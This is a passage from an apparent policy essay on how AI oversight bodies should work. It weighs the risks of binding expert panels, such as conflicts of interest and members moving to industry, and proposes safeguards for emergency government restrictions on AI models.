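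Binding expert panels could also give a small group of specialists a great deal of power. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN panel, and the researcher Matthias Samwald each chaired a group that drafted the EU's code, and both now sit on the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the Act. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of California's working group, has since agreed to join Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. A binding panel would therefore need rules on holding several posts and on moving to industry, though none of this shows that anyone gave bad advice. Politicians would still be tempted to replace the panel's members, as happened to the US vaccine committee.

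These objections are much weaker against a panel that can start a review, obtain evidence and demand a public answer, while officials make the final decision. The EU's panel comes closest to this model, although the AI Office can refuse its requests for information and need not explain why it closes an alert.

Emergency powers need a different safeguard, because a government facing an immediate danger may not have time to consult anyone. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to make the government disclose each restriction, let companies challenge it in court, and possibly reserve the right for Congress to overturn it. If those rules had applied in June, the Commerce Department could still have acted within three days, but it would have had to tell the public why.
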